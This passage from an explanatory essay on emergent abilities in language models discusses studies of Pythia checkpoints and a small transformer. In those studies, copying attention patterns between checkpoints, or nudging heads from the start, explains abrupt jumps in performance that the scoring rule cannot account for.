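The best reply to the objection comes from changing the network itself. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, on tasks such as continuing a repeated list of numbers. They tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the right token, which stayed close to zero and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

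They then ran the checkpoint from before the rise with attention patterns copied from the checkpoint after it, one head at a time. Copying the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads at once recovered most of the improvement. The scoring rule cannot explain this, because the rule was the same with and without the copied patterns.

The result also suggests that many of the necessary components were in place before the jump, since the earlier checkpoint needed only better attention patterns to do the task. The jump would then show when the last missing components formed, as in the induction circuit, where the loss drops only when all three subcircuits are strong enough. These missing components were spread over many heads. The list of heads also depends on the researchers' choices, because they left out heads that had come to attend more to the first token throughout the prompt, even though many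 of these had ranked among the most helpful at early checkpoints.

The timing varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that some seeds succeeded and others failed on other tasks too, even when they measured performance by the loss. An ability can therefore be all-or-nothing across training runs without appearing at a fixed point in training.

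Baherwani and colleagues also trained a small transformer to compute 16 outputs, each of which depends on three bits of the input. The loss fell in abrupt drops separated by long plateaus. They traced one drop to two heads that had together learned which positions to attend to for a single output, and networks trained from different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. When they nudged every head towards the right positions from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the whole task almost at once. Both networks had to compute the same 16 outputs, but counting units by drops in the loss would give several in one network and only one in the other.
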